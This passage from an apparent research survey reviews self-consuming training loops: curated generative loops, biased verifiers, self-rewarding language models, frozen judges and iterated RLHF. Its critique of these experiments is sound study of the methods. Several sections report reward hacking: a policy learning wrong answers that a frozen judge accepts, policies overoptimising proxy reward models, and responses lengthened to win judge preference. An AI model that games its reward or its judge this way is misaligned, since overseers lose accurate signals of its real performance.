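Accumulation may also fail in a pipeline with more than one stage. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, studied pipelines that first choose the most relevant variables and then fit a model to them. One test used 71 biological samples with measurements of 4,088 genes, and each generation of a labelling model supplied the labels for the next. They used the latest labels to choose genes, then fitted the final model twice, once with those labels and once with the real ones. Since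 the second fit used the real labels, any increase in its error had to come from the choice of genes. Its error increased under all three selection methods.

The second stage cannot use a gene discarded at the first, however good the later labels are. Zhang and Chen conclude that accumulation prevents this only if the pooled labels still rank the relevant variables above the others. If the pooled labels reverse that ranking, more data makes the ranking more precise but cannot correct it.

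### Imitation and feedback

Schaeffer's case for accumulation concerns pretraining, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of web text. Feedback pipelines often resemble the replace rule more closely. They train on responses from the latest policy, use tens of thousands of comparisons, and start each round from the previous round's weights. Schaeffer and colleagues dismiss one reassuring theoretical result because it assumes that each model starts from its predecessor's weights, which they say no frontier developer has done in pretraining, but this is common in preference training. Loss of variety over rounds is therefore a realistic concern in preference training, even if web-scale collapse is not.

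If a policy trained on AI preferences for five rounds produces less varied answers, some of the decline may come from training on a limited sample of its own output. A control can measure that part by training a matching policy for the same number of rounds to imitate randomly chosen responses of its own, with no preference labels. The rest of the decline could then be due to the labeller.

The control cannot show which way feedback will push a model. Sampling errors in the Gaussian loop are as likely to raise the mean as to lower it, whereas a labeller who prefers long answers pushes the model towards longer answers every round. Such a bias accumulates much faster, because over $t$ rounds equal steps in one direction cover a distance of $t$ steps, while random steps typically cover about $\sqrt t$. A labeller can also reject bad samples and stop a decline that imitation would continue.

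The usual measure of success does not carry over to feedback loops either. In an imitation loop, any move away from the original text counts as damage, but feedback is supposed to move the model away from its starting distribution, towards responses that people prefer, so perplexity might rise even as the model improves. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left loops in which people filter the generated data to future work. Experiments on such loops need a target that defines better and worse samples, as well as the distribution from which the first samples came.

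## 2024–2026: adding selection to loops with a known target

Developers rarely train a new model on everything the last one produced. They remove text that fails a grammar check, have a stronger model score what remains, or keep only the outputs that users chose. The unfiltered loops that ended in model collapse could not show whether selection stops the decline or only changes its direction. From 2024, researchers added selection to loops in which they knew the true answer or had written the preference themselves.

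### Choosing a favourite, round after round

Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each request, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. A public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, and later models may train on them. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, describe this kind of choice mathematically. A generator with distribution $p_t$ produces $K$ samples, and a user picks one of them with probability

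$$P(\text{pick } x_k) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}$$

where $r$ is the reward. With two samples, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The next generator trains only on the picks. If $K$ is very large and the generator fits the picks perfectly, then

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

After $t$ rounds, the probability of $x$ is its starting probability times $e^{t\,r(x)}$, up to a constant factor. This distribution is also the optimal policy under RLHF's KL-penalised objective with $\beta = 1/t$. Users who pick favourites therefore have the same effect as RLHF with a penalty that weakens every round, even though nobody trains a reward model.

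Suppose a generator produces plain and colourful pictures equally often, and the colourful ones have a reward one point higher. If users choose between two random pictures at a time, the colourful share rises from 50% to 62%, 72%, 82% and 89% over four rounds. If they choose among a very large number $K$ of pictures, it rises to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^r$ grows each round by at least

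$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward within the starting model's reach. The guaranteed gain is proportional to the variance, and selection uses the variance up. In the limit, every output has reward $r_*$. Outputs with equal rewards keep the relative frequencies they had in the starting model, so variety disappears completely only if one output beats all the others. But this calculation assumes unlimited samples. In a real loop, sampling error would gradually wear away the remaining variety too.

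The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, a generator produced 50,000 images and Ferbach and colleagues kept 2,500, using rewards from a fixed image classifier instead of people. When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes dominated the generated images within ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it considered most likely. This reward did not target a particular class, but the class proportions still diverged steadily because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. The average reward kept improving, so tracking it alone would not have revealed this change.

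Adding real data limited the damage. When selected images made up a third of the training data and real images the rest, the classes stayed roughly balanced, and the reward rose before levelling off. The proof that the model stays within a fixed KL distance of its starting point requires the selected share to be below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of images to choose from, so below a quarter when there are four.

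Real data preserves variety, but it does not protect users' preferences. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, ran a similar loop on CIFAR-10 and corrupted some of the choices. The generator drifted towards aeroplanes, the preferred class, when the choices were uncorrupted, but corrupted choices disrupted its alignment with users' preferences. Adding real images moved the outputs back towards the real distribution, but a limited amount did not protect against the corrupted choices.

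### A verifier with a bias

In Ferbach's model, whatever users prefer is good by definition. In other applications there is a true answer, and the person or model doing the selecting may be wrong about it. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, added a fallible verifier to linear regression. The true rule is $y = x^\top\theta^\star$ plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The verifier's knowledge is a ball with centre $\theta_c$ and radius $r$, which they assume contains $\theta^\star$. It accepts a sample if

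$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \;\le\; r\,\|x\| + \sigma_c$$

The term $r\|x\|$ is the most that a prediction from any parameters in the ball can differ from the prediction at the centre, and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. The model being trained receives only the accepted samples, not $\theta_c$ or $r$. The distance $\Delta = \|\theta^\star - \theta_c\|$ is the verifier's bias, and a smaller $r$ makes the verifier more selective. The ball contains the true parameters $\theta^\star$, so the bias cannot exceed $r$. The setup therefore excludes verifiers that are both very strict and badly wrong.

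The first model learns from real data. In each later round, the current model labels new inputs, and the next model trains only on the labeled samples that the verifier accepts. Yi and colleagues fix the number of accepted samples in every direction of the input space, so a stricter verifier does not leave the next model with less data. A difference in the amount of data would confound any comparison between verifiers.

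The mechanism is easiest to follow in one dimension. Suppose the true mean is 0, the standard deviation is 1, and the verifier accepts samples between −0.5 and 1.5. The accepted interval contains the truth, but its centre is 0.5. In each round, the current model draws unlimited samples from a normal distribution with mean $x$ and standard deviation 1. The average of the accepted samples becomes the new mean:

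$$T(x) = x + \frac{\phi(-0.5-x)-\phi(1.5-x)}{\Phi(1.5-x)-\Phi(-0.5-x)}$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. Starting from the correct mean of 0, the verifier rejects more low samples than high ones. The mean therefore moves to 0.36, then to 0.46 and 0.49, and on towards 0.5. The model began with the right answer, and with no sampling error at all it ends exactly at the verifier's centre.

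Each round removes about 71% of the mean's remaining distance to 0.5. An interval half as wide, from 0 to 1, would remove about 92%, and one twice as wide about 23%, but the mean would still converge to 0.5. Selectivity therefore changes how fast the mean converges but not the value it converges to, which depends on the verifier's bias. Yi and colleagues also prove that the mean never converges if the interval has only one limit. If the verifier rejects only high values, for example, the mean keeps falling, but more and more slowly.

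The example treats the standard deviation as known and resets it to 1 every round. If the model estimated it from the accepted samples instead, the standard deviation would fall to 0.53 after one round and 0.45 after two. The mean would move only to 0.36 and 0.40, because the narrower distribution would give the verifier fewer samples to reject. Fixing the standard deviation makes the verifier's effect on the mean easy to see but hides the loss of variety in the samples.

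### When one round helps and more rounds hurt

Yi and colleagues divide the expected squared error after one round into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat\theta^1-\theta^\star\|^2 = \text{synthetic variance} + \text{verification variance} + \text{verification bias}$$

Synthetic variance comes from training on a finite number of generated samples and is proportional to $1/n_1$, where $n_1$ is the number of accepted samples. Verification variance is the first model's sampling error that remains after filtering. Verification bias is the squared distance between the new estimate's average and the truth. Filtering reduces the error inherited from the real data but introduces the verifier's error, and the round helps if the reduction is larger.

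The trade-off is easy to calculate in one dimension. Suppose the first mean comes from 100 real samples, so its expected squared error is 0.01. Also suppose that the accepted interval is two units wide and synthetic samples are unlimited. The table gives approximate expected squared errors for three verifiers.

| Centre of the accepted interval | Real data only | Round 1 | Round 2 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
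| 0 (unbiased) | 0.0100 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.0100 | 0.0081 | 0.0121 | 0.0144 |
| 0.5 | 0.0100 | 0.128 | 0.210 | 0.25 |

With the slightly biased verifier, the first round improves the model, but the second leaves it worse than it was at the start. Stopping the experiment after one round would have made filtering look effective. The unbiased verifier keeps reducing the error, but it needs several rounds even with unlimited synthetic data, because each round transfers only part of the verifier's knowledge to the model.

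For regression with $p$ inputs, let $D_k$ be the expected squared distance between the model after $k$ rounds and the verifier's centre. Yi and colleagues prove that some constant $\rho$ below 1 limits this distance in every round:

$$D_{k+1} \le \rho^2 D_k + \frac{\rho\, p\,\sigma^2}{n_k}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of accepted samples per direction that train the next model. The first term is the shrinking distance from the verifier's centre. The second is the sampling error that the round adds, which vanishes only if the number of accepted samples keeps growing. (The appendix defines $\rho$ using the midpoint of the accepted interval where it should use half the width, a slip that does not affect the conclusion.)

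### Regression, handwritten digits and news summaries

Simulated regressions matched the theory. With eight inputs, 100 real samples and 800 synthetic ones, a single filtered round reduced the error when the verifier's bias was small and increased it when the bias was large. Yi and colleagues then ran 60 rounds, increasing the sample size from 100 to 5,500. With a bias of 1, the estimate settled at the verifier's centre, and did so sooner when the verifier was more selective. If the inputs have unit variance, ordinary regression on 100 real samples would typically miss the true parameters by about 0.3, so the loop would end roughly three times as far from the truth as it began. With an unbiased verifier, training with filtering did consistently better than without it. Random inputs and differently shaped knowledge regions gave similar results.

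The image experiment used MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training. Yi and colleagues trained a small image generator, a variational autoencoder, on only 500 of them and then retrained it on its own output for 40 rounds. The verifier was a separate network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and the best-scoring 10% of images of each digit went into the next round. Without this per-digit quota, the digits that are easiest to draw would have come to dominate the images, as aeroplanes did in Ferbach's experiment.

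The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measured image quality by comparing the statistics of image features in real and generated sets, with lower values being better. With a verifier trained on all 60,000 real digits, FID improved quickly and then levelled off, reaching 21.17 in the best run. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 scored 17.56. Without verification, the images deteriorated severely. Verifiers trained on fewer real digits produced smaller gains, early plateaus or a decline.

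The strong verifier had learned from 120 times as many real digits as the generator, so much of the improvement probably came from knowledge passing from the verifier to the generator. In a further test that supports this, the generator itself started from all 60,000 digits. Filtering then no longer improved its FID, although it still prevented the collapse seen without filtering.

A different measure, the negative evidence lower bound (ELBO), showed the reversal that the theory predicts. This loss reflects how well the generator accounts for real test digits. In Yi and colleagues' 50-round runs, it improved for about 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened, ending near 111, compared with 92 for a generator trained on all the real digits. FID kept improving in the later rounds. The verifier rewarded realistic-looking digits, and the images looked more realistic while the model became worse at representing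 the full range of handwriting. Whether a loop appears to succeed can therefore depend on which measure a study reports.

The language experiment used SmolLM2-135M, a 135-million-parameter model, and XSum, a set of news articles paired with short summaries. Yi and colleagues first trained the model on 12.5% of the training set. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the training articles, and the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with the reference summaries, as measured by ROUGE-1, became the next training data. Test scores rose over the early rounds and then stabilised, while scores in a run without this selection fluctuated around their starting value.

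This shows that selection can turn an unproductive loop into a productive one, but it does not test the claim about biased verifiers. The verifier scored each summary against the reference with the same measure used for the final score, so the verifier had no bias within the experiment. It also used reference summaries for the whole training set, although the model had trained directly on only an eighth of them. An arm trained on all the references would show how much the loop loses by receiving that information only through selection. The model wrote only its most likely summary of each article, so the filter chose among articles rather than alternative summaries, and may have favoured articles that were easy to summarise.

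### Two parties with different preferences

Often more than one party selects. A company filters its model's training data, and the public decides which of the model's outputs to share. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study a loop with both selectors in *The Alignment Game*. In each round, the company (the "owner") selects from a pool according to its own reward, and a model trains on the selection. The public then selects from the new model's outputs, and the selected outputs join the dataset for later rounds. Both parties choose by the same rule as Ferbach's users.

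The outcome depends on how much the two parties' favourite outputs overlap. If both parties have the same favourites, the model converges on them, so complete agreement causes the greatest loss of variety. If they share only some favourites, only those survive, and the model loses outputs that one party loves and the other merely tolerates. Falahati and colleagues conclude that if they share none, the owner's favourites survive and the public can only choose among them.

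This last conclusion seems too strong. Suppose there are only two kinds of output, A and B, and the owner prefers A by one point while the public prefers B by three. With large pools, each selection by the owner multiplies the odds of A over B by $e$, and each selection by the public divides them by $e^3$. If the public's choices feed into the next round, B takes over, although the theorem predicts A. The result should therefore depend on how strong each party's preferences are, not only on who selects first.

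The simulations do not show whether the order of selection or its strictness explains the outcome. In one, the owner and the public preferred separate circles on a plane, and the points ended up inside the owner's circle. But the owner also selected more strictly, keeping 100 points from a pool of 1,000 or more, while the public kept 50 out of 200. Reversing the order while keeping each party's strictness the same would separate the two explanations.

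Another simulation used GPT-2, with preferences about response length in words. When the preferences conflicted, responses settled at around four words. This result fits the theorem if the owner wanted three or four words, as stated in a figure caption, but not if the owner wanted one to three, as stated in the main text.

Falahati and colleagues also present an impossibility theorem. When the parties' favourites differ, no loop of this kind can keep the favourites of both, give both equal influence and produce a result that does not depend on the starting model. They suggest that designers must choose which property to give up. But by their convergence results, the loop always eliminates at least one party's distinctive favourites, so giving up either of the other two properties would not keep the favourites of both. A designer would need to change the loop, for example by adding real data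 each round.

### When models train on each other's output

Selecting data for one model may also affect others. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), analyses two models that train on real data, on their own output and on each other's. Some of the generated data is curated, meaning selected by humans, and the paper represents this selection with Ferbach's choice rule.

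Their convergence condition concerns how strongly each model reacts to changes in its training data. For one model, let $\varepsilon$ measure how much its training data shifts when the two models' parameters move, $L$ how much the gradient of its loss responds to that shift, and $\gamma$ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The ratio $u = L\varepsilon/\gamma$ then limits how far the model's best parameters can move in response. With $v$ as the same ratio for the other model, the condition is

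$$\kappa = \max\left\{\frac{2u+v}{1-u},\ \frac{u+2v}{1-v},\ u+v\right\} < 1$$

which amounts to requiring that both $3u+v$ and $u+3v$ be less than 1. For two equally sensitive models, each ratio must be below a quarter. The models then approach a stable point, and their distance from it shrinks by at least a factor of $\kappa$ every round. More real data makes the training data less sensitive to the models, which lowers $\kappa$.

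At the stable point, more curation raises a model's reward if the resulting change in its parameters points towards higher reward. That change includes the other model's reaction. In an example from the paper, curation pushes a text model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction $(1,-1)$, and the reward is the first coordinate. The direct effect on the reward is positive. But an image model $\phi$ adapts to the text model, which adapts in turn:

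$$\theta = \phi + \lambda\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \phi = \frac17\begin{pmatrix}-9&6\\6&3\end{pmatrix}\theta$$

Here $\lambda$ is the amount of curation. Solving the two equations gives a reward of $-0.5\lambda$, so more curation lowers it.

The example is flawed, however, because retraining would move away from the stable point. The matrix has an eigenvalue of about −1.64, so a deviation in the corresponding direction grows by 64% each time it passes through both models. If this kind of system satisfied $\kappa<1$, the reaction would be too weak for such a reversal unless the curation pointed almost at right angles to the reward, with a cosine below 1/15. A 24-dimensional simulation by Zhang and colleagues gives better evidence because its loop converges. In that simulation, more curation for one model lowered the other's reward when the models were strongly linked.

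For the image experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained two generators on CIFAR-10, one with a reward for warm colours and the other for cool ones. In each round, they trained both on 8,000 images, half real and half curated. They then added 2,000 curated images to the warm model's data. They repeated the comparison in six settings that differed in how much of each model's generated data came from the other model.

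The extra curation raised the warm model's reward when no more than 30% of its generated data came from the cool model, but lowered it in a setting with a larger share. When the two models relied mainly on each other, with shares of 70% and 80%, neither scored well and the added images made little difference.

The extra images also reduced the share of real images in the warm model's training set from 50% to 40% and made the set a quarter larger. Adding 2,000 unselected images with the same mix of sources would separate the effect of selection from those changes. No people took part in the "human" curation. A formula scored the colours, and the easiest way to score well was to fill the picture with a single shade. In several settings, many images became blurry blocks of colour in which the original subject was unrecognisable. The experiment is good evidence that more selection does not always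 raise the score it selects for, but it provides little evidence about how often this happens with real preferences.

Such effects can go largely unnoticed when each model is evaluated only on its intended task. In a test with two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, one copy summarised long articles and the other paraphrased short texts. Each trained entirely on data from the other. Their scores on their own tasks hardly changed, but they improved when given the other copy's kind of input.

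### Convexity, fixed preferences and fixed verifiers

The convergence theorem for interacting models depends on convexity more than the other results do. It requires each model's loss to be strongly convex, with a single minimum and curvature above some positive bound everywhere, which is not true of neural networks. The image generators converged anyway, so convergence may be more common than the theorem guarantees. But without convexity there may be several stable points, and the effect of curation may differ between them. Repeating the six settings from different starting weights would test this. Ferbach's main result does not need convexity, but it assumes that each generator fits its training data perfectly. Yi's proof relies on linear regression with a known noise level.

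Collapse onto the favourites depends on the preference staying the same. If the reward changes from round to round, with large $K$ the starting probabilities are multiplied by $e^{r_1+r_2+\dots+r_t}$. If users favour colourful pictures in odd rounds and plain ones equally strongly in even rounds, the shares swing back and forth without collapsing. Only the persistent part of the preference accumulates. People may also come to like what they often see, which would make the collapse faster and more dependent on the starting model. Falahati and colleagues leave this case to future work.

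Convergence to the verifier's centre also requires a fixed verifier. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the verifier's centre moves halfway towards the model's new mean after every round. The model still starts at 0 and the verifier at 0.5, but they now meet at about 0.42, and they would meet at a different point if the model started elsewhere. An experimenter can infer a fixed verifier's bias from where the loop ends, but when the verifier changes with the model, the endpoint depends on both the verifier's original bias and the model's starting position.

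## 2024–2026: repeated preference training, one component changed at a time

Yi's experiments kept the verifier fixed across rounds. In 2024, researchers began to train language models in loops where the judge changes too, because the policy itself is the judge. Yuan and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). Wang, Wang and colleagues rebuilt it in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) to change parts of it.

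### A model that labels its own responses

Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned a model to respond and judge, using 5,000 example answers and 1,871 example judgments. In each round, the model wrote seven responses to every new prompt and was instructed to score each out of five points. Wang and colleagues paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The updated model then wrote and scored the responses for the next round. Wu and colleagues (2024) extended the idea in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, where the model also evaluates its own judgments to become a better judge.

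When Wang and colleagues ran the original loop on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, its win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark rose from 6.0% before the first round to 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7% over four rounds. The opponent was a version of GPT-4, and GPT-4o judged the comparisons. These results don't show why the loop raised the win rate, because each round changed both the weights shared by the policy and the judge and the responses used to form the next pairs. A gain in round 3 could come from better judgments, better responses to choose among, or simply more training. Meta-Rewarding makes the causes harder to separate because it deliberately improves the judge along with the policy.

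In repeated preference training, controls can separate the effects of changes to the judge from those of changes to the responses. If the judge is saved before the first round and kept frozen, any difference from the original loop comes from updating the judge. Using an outside judge usually changes two things at once, since it is a different model and also stays fixed. Taking the rejected responses from an earlier checkpoint keeps that side of each pair from improving with the policy.

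The last control, equal data per round, has to fix the number of pairs as well as the number of prompts. The self-rewarding loop drops any prompt whose best and worst responses receive the same score. As a model's responses grow more alike, ties should become more common, so later rounds may train on fewer pairs.

### Rejected responses from an earlier checkpoint

Wang and colleagues suspected that the loop weakens its own training signal. They had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs from every round, and the score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank ninefold over the four rounds. A fixed outside scorer was important because scores from a judge that changes every round would not be comparable across rounds.

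The gradient of the DPO loss shows why a narrow gap might slow learning. With $m$ again standing for the quantity inside $\sigma$, it is

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

If the chosen and rejected responses are close paraphrases, the two gradients in the last bracket nearly cancel. (The paper's appendix also treats a value of $m$ near zero as a sign of a weak signal, but $m$ is zero for every pair at the start of any round.)

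The remedy has two parts. To choose the rejected response, the model from before the first round also generates seven responses, and its worst one replaces the current model's worst if it scores lower. To choose the preferred response, DPO trains a temporary copy of the current model on these pairs. The copy generates seven more responses, and its best one replaces the current model's best if it scores higher. Wang and colleagues call the copy the "future" model and discard it after the round. The current model does all the scoring. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after the last round. Arena-Hard is a second benchmark with GPT-4o as judge. Length-controlled win rates adjust for the judge's bias toward longer responses.

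| Source of the pairs | Rounds | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model only | 4 | 19.7% | 19.9% | 8.8 |
| Current model, plus initial model for rejected responses | 4 | 29.1% | 25.7% | 13.4 |
| The same, plus "future" model for chosen responses | 2 | 29.4% | 27.9% | 14.6 |

The first two rows have the same number of rounds and differ only in where rejected responses may come from. That change raises the win rate by 9.4 points and the length-controlled win rate by 5.8. But it also doubles the pool from which the loop picks the worst response, and the lowest of 14 scores is usually lower than the lowest of seven, even when one model wrote all the responses. An arm that drew 14 responses from the current model would show how much of the gain comes from the older checkpoint.

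The last row has two rounds because each round needs two DPO runs, which makes the number of training runs equal. But the full method writes and scores 21 responses per prompt in each round, compared with seven in the original loop, so it produces 50% more responses over the whole experiment. None of these comparisons was repeated with different seeds, so small differences, such as the one between the last two win rates, may be due to chance.

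### Outside judges and longer responses

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the judge by replacing self-judgment with two sizes of AutoJ, a separate model trained for evaluation. Each cell gives the win rate after the last round, followed by the length-controlled win rate.

| Judge during training | Original loop, 4 rounds | Temporal version, 2 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 19.7% / 19.9% | 29.4% / 27.9% |
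| AutoJ, 6B | 22.4% / 21.0% | 28.6% / 22.3% |
| AutoJ, 13B | 28.9% / 19.6% | 35.4% / 19.9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude from win rates that self-judgment may have no advantage over a stronger outside judge. The larger AutoJ beats self-judgment by 9 points in the original loop. After adjustment for length, however, the two are level there, and self-judgment leads by 8 points in the temporal version. Between the first and second rounds of the temporal version, the win rate with the 13B judge rose from 31.3% to 35.4%, while the length-controlled rate fell from 26.6% to 19.9%. Training with this judge seems to have made the policy write longer responses, which GPT-4o then preferred.

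According to the paper, its method also works whichever judge supplies the scores. The method does raise raw win rates by 6 to 10 points under all three judges. But after the last round, it raises length-controlled win rates by 8.0 points with self-judgment, 1.4 with the small AutoJ and 0.3 with the large one. The benefit of changing the pairs therefore depends on the judge, and a test with only one judge would not show this interaction.

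AutoJ never updates, but it also differs from the self-judge in its training, and no arm used a frozen copy of the model as its own judge. The comparison therefore cannot show whether updating the judge helps or hurts. The evaluation may also favour self-judgment, because GPT-4o helped select the example judgments used to train the model as a judge and later decided the win rates.

### The error rate of a frozen judge

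In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) started the policy and the judge from the same model, Qwen 2.5 7B, but froze the judge. They trained the policy with GRPO, rewarding each answer that the judge marked correct. The tasks were mathematical, so a program could check the same answers and measure how often the judge was wrong. The judge saw only the final answer, so the policy could not increase its reward by writing a persuasive explanation.

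In the first task, Countdown, the policy has to reach a target number by combining a few given numbers with arithmetic. Simonds and colleagues tried four sets of instructions for the judge. Early in training, the judge caught nearly all wrong answers with all four. Later, with the three less explicit sets, the policy learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the judge's scores rose further above the true ones. With the most explicit set, the policy improved by about 20% over the baseline, as did a policy rewarded by the checking program.

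This experiment changes only one stage and has known correct answers, and it shows that a frozen model can replace an exact checker on a simple task. The result is not fully independent of those answers, because Simonds and colleagues had repeatedly revised the instructions to reduce the number of wrong answers accepted, and measuring that number requires a way to check the answers.

On simple integrals, the frozen judge wrongly accepted about 10% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejected about 10% of correct ones. The policy still improved, but during training the judge gradually accepted a larger share of incorrect answers, while the share of correct answers it rejected stayed about the same.

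A fixed set of weights can have a rising error rate because the answers it sees change. Say that 40% of a policy's answers are wrong and the judge accepts a tenth of those, so 4% of all answers are wrong but rewarded. Training discourages the wrong answers that the judge catches. If it halves them, from 36% to 18%, and leaves the rewarded ones at 4%, the judge now accepts 4 of every 22 wrong answers, or 18%. The judge is no worse than before, but the wrong answers that remain are the ones it can't recognise. An error rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the rate several rounds later. (Some of the measured errors may not be errors at all, because the program could not read correct answers in the wrong format.)

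Simonds and colleagues then had Qwen 2.5 7B also write its own practice integrals. Its score on the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, rose 8 points to 43%, compared with the 42% they report for GPT-4o. The exam has only 20 problems, so a gain of 8 points is less than two problems. Progress eventually stopped, which they attribute to the frozen judge. An arm with an updated judge could test that explanation, but they leave it to future work.

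In a final experiment, GPT-4o judged a stronger policy, a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of a DeepSeek reasoning model. The policy's score rose from 50% to 67%, so a judge can help a policy that already outperforms it on the task. Because this experiment changed both the policy and the judge, its larger gain can't be credited to the judge alone.

### What one round passes to the next

Developers have to decide what each round inherits from earlier rounds, even when the labeller is perfectly consistent. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied three such decisions in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their labels came from a fixed gold reward model, the 7-billion-parameter AlpacaFarm model that Coste and colleagues had used, which simulates people whose preferences never change. The experiments therefore don't directly test an AI judge that changes with the policy, but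 they isolate the effects of everything else that a round passes on.

In each round, a Pythia policy with 410 million parameters responded to 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled a pair of responses to each prompt. Wolf and colleagues then trained a proxy reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters on the labels, always from the same initial weights, and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran four rounds, with eight seeds per arm except for one arm with four. They tested the policies on 2,000 unseen prompts every 300 steps, which let them compare arms at equal KL distance from the supervised model.

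| What carries over | Options tested |
|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only; all rounds pooled; a sample from all rounds, no larger than one round's data |
| Reward models | Latest only; the mean or the lowest score of all rounds' models; one model with their averaged weights |
| Starting policy | The supervised model every time; the previous round's final policy; a point between the previous round's initial and final weights |

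They changed one factor at a time from a common setup instead of crossing all three.

Pooling all the preference data worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats from the supervised model. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold scores of first-round policies fell below zero, while those of fourth-round policies stayed positive under all three ways of handling the data. These three methods resemble the replace, accumulate and fixed-budget rules from research on model collapse, except that the labels here never deteriorate.

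By round 4, the pooled arm's reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons and the other arms' models on 1,000 each. The sampled arm did only slightly better than the arm that used the same amount of data from the latest round alone. Most of the advantage of pooling therefore seems to come from the quantity of data rather than the mixture of old and new responses. That advantage may also be unusually large at this scale, since Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. An extra arm could train for one round on 4,000 comparisons of the supervised model's responses. If it matched the pooled arm, collecting new responses each round would have added nothing beyond more data.

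In the pooled arm, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed each round, but the gains shrank and, for most methods, flattened after three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every arm. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after standardising both to mean zero and variance one. As the policy trained, the distributions first moved closer together, then moved apart again at high KL, fastest in the first round. This comparison can reveal problems among the highest scores that an average hides. It cannot show whether the two models score particular responses similarly, because a proxy that ranked every response backwards could still have the same distribution of scores.

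**Reward models.** With 70-million-parameter proxies, combining the models from all rounds brought no clear benefit over using the latest one. With 160-million-parameter proxies, every method improved. The mean and lowest-score rules improved most, and by the fourth round they had nearly caught up with pooled data, the best method at that size. The value of combining reward models thus depended on their size, and testing only the smaller proxies would have led the researchers to reject an effective approach.

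These combinations also differ from those of Coste and colleagues, whose five proxies were trained on the same data. Here each member was trained on a different round, so by round 4 the combined models covered all 4,000 comparisons. Training one model on the pooled data would use the same labels, but combining separate models may require each to be large enough to learn something reliable from a quarter of them.

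**Starting policies.** Restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's final weights overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Under the same rule for preference data, restarted policies improved every round. New reward models therefore did not correct a policy that had already overoptimised, which Wolf and colleagues attribute to a loss of variety in its outputs. Starting from a point between the old and new weights gave steady improvement on average, particularly with larger proxies, but seeds that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

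The arms also differed in total training. By the end of round 4, a policy that never restarted had trained for 24,000 PPO steps, and a restarted one for 6,000. The KL penalty also gave the policy that never restarted less protection, because it measured distance from the policy's starting point in that round, which was already far from the supervised model. An arm that continued from an early, healthy checkpoint would test whether continuing is harmful in itself or only after too much optimisation.

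Gao predicted that dividing a fixed distance into several short rounds should raise the gold score. Wolf and colleagues gave every round the full 6,000 steps, so the failure of their continued policies does not refute this prediction. Their result shows what happens when developers replace the reward model only after the policy has exploited the old one.

### Training that improves and then collapses

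A study with four rounds or fewer can easily miss a later decline. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 rounds of the existing R-Zero method on Qwen3-4B-Base. One copy of the model, the Questioner, generates mathematics problems, and another, the Solver, answers each several times. With no outside judge or answer key, the method treats the Solver's most common answer as correct and rewards the Solver for matching it.

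The table shows results from eight attempts at each of 500 held-out problems with known answers. The third column is the share of problems solved at least once, and the last is the number of different correct solutions per problem.

| Round | Accuracy of one attempt | Solved within eight attempts | Distinct correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
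| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

An experiment that stopped at round 4 would have shown steady improvement. Wang, Li and colleagues found the same rise, plateau and decline in all six methods they tracked on this model. They report averages over five training runs, so an unlucky seed is unlikely to explain the pattern.

The way the loop selects questions may contribute to the decline. It rewards the Questioner for problems on which about half of the Solver's answers agree, and the Solver trains only on such problems. An answer treated as correct with barely half the votes is less trustworthy than one that nearly every attempt reaches. Strict marking could also explain some of the decline. An answer counted only if it matched the reference exactly, and elsewhere in the paper the same model scores 68% on MATH before any training, far above the 43% peak here. If the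 Solver gradually changed how it writes its answers, its score would fall even if it were still solving as many problems correctly.

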